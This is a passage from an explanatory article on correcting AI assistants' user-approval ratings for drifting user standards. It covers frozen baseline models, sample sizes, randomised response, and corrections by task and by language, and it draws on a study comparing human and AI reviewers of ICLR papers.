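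This goes wrong if dissatisfied people are the ones who try the rival. Suppose 20 of the 80 users who hadn't tried the rival now try it, and 65% of those 20 approved of the product before and still do.

| | Before the release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Users without the rival | 80, with 80% approval | 60, with 85% approval |
| Users of the rival | 20, with 60% approval | 40, with 62.5% approval |
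| Raw average | 76% | 76% |
| Average with the original mix | 76% | 80.5% |

The adjusted figure rises by 4.5 points even though nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this, the company can survey the same people before and after the release and compare the earlier and later ratings of the 20 who switched groups.

Exposure data also raise privacy concerns. If answers are linked to accounts, the company can see which competitors a customer is considering and could use that to decide who gets a discount. The company can make the question optional, use the answers only for group averages and then delete them.

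A survey can also use randomised response to ask whether people have used a rival model. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and say yes on heads and no on tails. If 35% say yes, about 20% have used the rival, since (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.2, but no single answer reveals whether that person did. This design needs nearly six times as many answers as a direct question to reach the same precision.

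### How many ratings a correction needs

If p is the thumbs-up share and n the number of ratings, the standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p) / n). At 75% approval, a standard error of half a percentage point requires

n = 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.005² = 7,500 ratings.

If users rate 1% of answers, the company needs 750,000 answers in each period. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found at Google, it needs 1.25 million.

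A corrected change is less precise than an uncorrected one because it combines four shares. With 7,500 ratings for each share, its standard error is about one point, so the five-point gain in the first example would have a 95% interval of roughly three to seven points. The live product usually has plenty of ratings, so most of the error comes from the frozen model's ratings. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 15,000 ratings of the frozen model per period, or 1.5 million answers at a 1% rating rate. That is 1.5% of the traffic for a product that gives 100 million answers per period, but 30% for one that gives 5 million.

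These figures assume independent ratings. If each rater gives five ratings with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the company needs 2.2 times as many. Events that affect everyone in a given week can matter even more. Chen and colleagues report that allowing for such events raised the standard error of the main trend on Arena from 0.07 to 0.18 points. Collecting more ratings in the same week doesn't reduce this error, but re-anchoring removes most of it, because the same events affect the ratings of both the live and frozen models.

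The correction also gives some users worse answers. If the frozen model satisfies users 72% of the time and the live product 79%, answering 1.5 million requests with the frozen model leaves about 105,000 more of them without a satisfactory answer. The frozen model may also have safety faults that the company has since fixed. The company could instead run the frozen model in the background, show users only the live answer, and have a panel rate both. No user then gets a worse answer, and the company needs far fewer answers because the panel rates every one it sees. But this measures the panel's standard instead of the users', and the company needs permission to show users' questions to other people.

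Frozen models also go out of date. Suppose a tenth of questions concern recent events, and the frozen model's approval on them falls from 78% to 38% because its training data predates those events. Its overall approval falls by four points even though users' standards haven't changed, and the live product appears to gain four points just by staying current. The company can leave such questions out or replace the frozen model regularly. If it replaces the model, it should run the old and new frozen models together for a while so that it can add the change measured with one to the change measured with the other, though each replacement adds some error.

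### Separate corrections for tasks and groups

A single correction works only if users' standards change equally for every kind of request. Suppose code and writing each account for half the ratings. If a rival releases a strong coding model and users become harsher about code but not about writing, a single correction will not work.

| | Code | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 80% to 68% | 80% to 80% | −6 points |
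| Live product | 82% to 76% | 82% to 79% | −4.5 points |
| Change after one overall correction | 0 points | +3 points | +1.5 points |
| Change after separate corrections | +6 points | −3 points | +1.5 points |

Both methods give the same average. But with one overall correction, the company would think the model's writing had improved when it had worsened, and would miss a large improvement in its code.

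Drift can differ between languages. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pairs of models in Arena, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.53 points a month for English prompts but by 3.75 for Korean prompts. Subtracting the overall trend of 1.71 points a month would leave about two points a month uncorrected in Korean, or about 12 points after half a year.

Standards can also change for one feature of an answer and not another. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) studied 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. It compared these with 81,850 reviews of papers from the same years, which one family of AI models wrote in early 2025 using a single prompt. Because the AI reviewer was the same for every paper, a change in how it scored a feature should come from the papers.

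Human reviewers used to give higher scores to papers with long general words in their abstracts. The association between these words and human scores fell from 0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, while the association with the AI reviewer's scores barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. The human and AI trends did not diverge in this way for variety in sentence length, which people continued to reward. Zheng suggests that reviewers stopped valuing elaborate vocabulary when AI made it easy to produce, although a change of taste alone would produce the same pattern. He put scores on a common scale within each year, so his method can detect changes in what reviewers value but not whether they became harsher overall.

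Users of AI assistants could similarly stop rewarding polished prose once every assistant writes well, while caring as much as before about accuracy. An overall correction would miss this change. The company could detect it by comparing which features raise users' ratings with which raise the scores from an automated judge. The judge must stay fixed, which rules out a model that its provider updates. Comparing only total scores can hide such differences. In Zheng's data, the AI's scores agreed with people's about as well as reviewers usually agree with one another, even though the AI's scores and people's scores depended on different things.

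Correcting each task separately requires many more answers. With ten tasks and a 1% rating rate, collecting 7,500 ratings of the frozen model for each task would take 7.5 million answers per period. One compromise combines each task's own correction with the overall one, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If standards typically differ between tasks by three points, and a task's own estimate has a standard error of four, that estimate gets 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%, of the weight. The more ratings a task has, the closer the combined correction is to the task's own estimate rather than the overall one.
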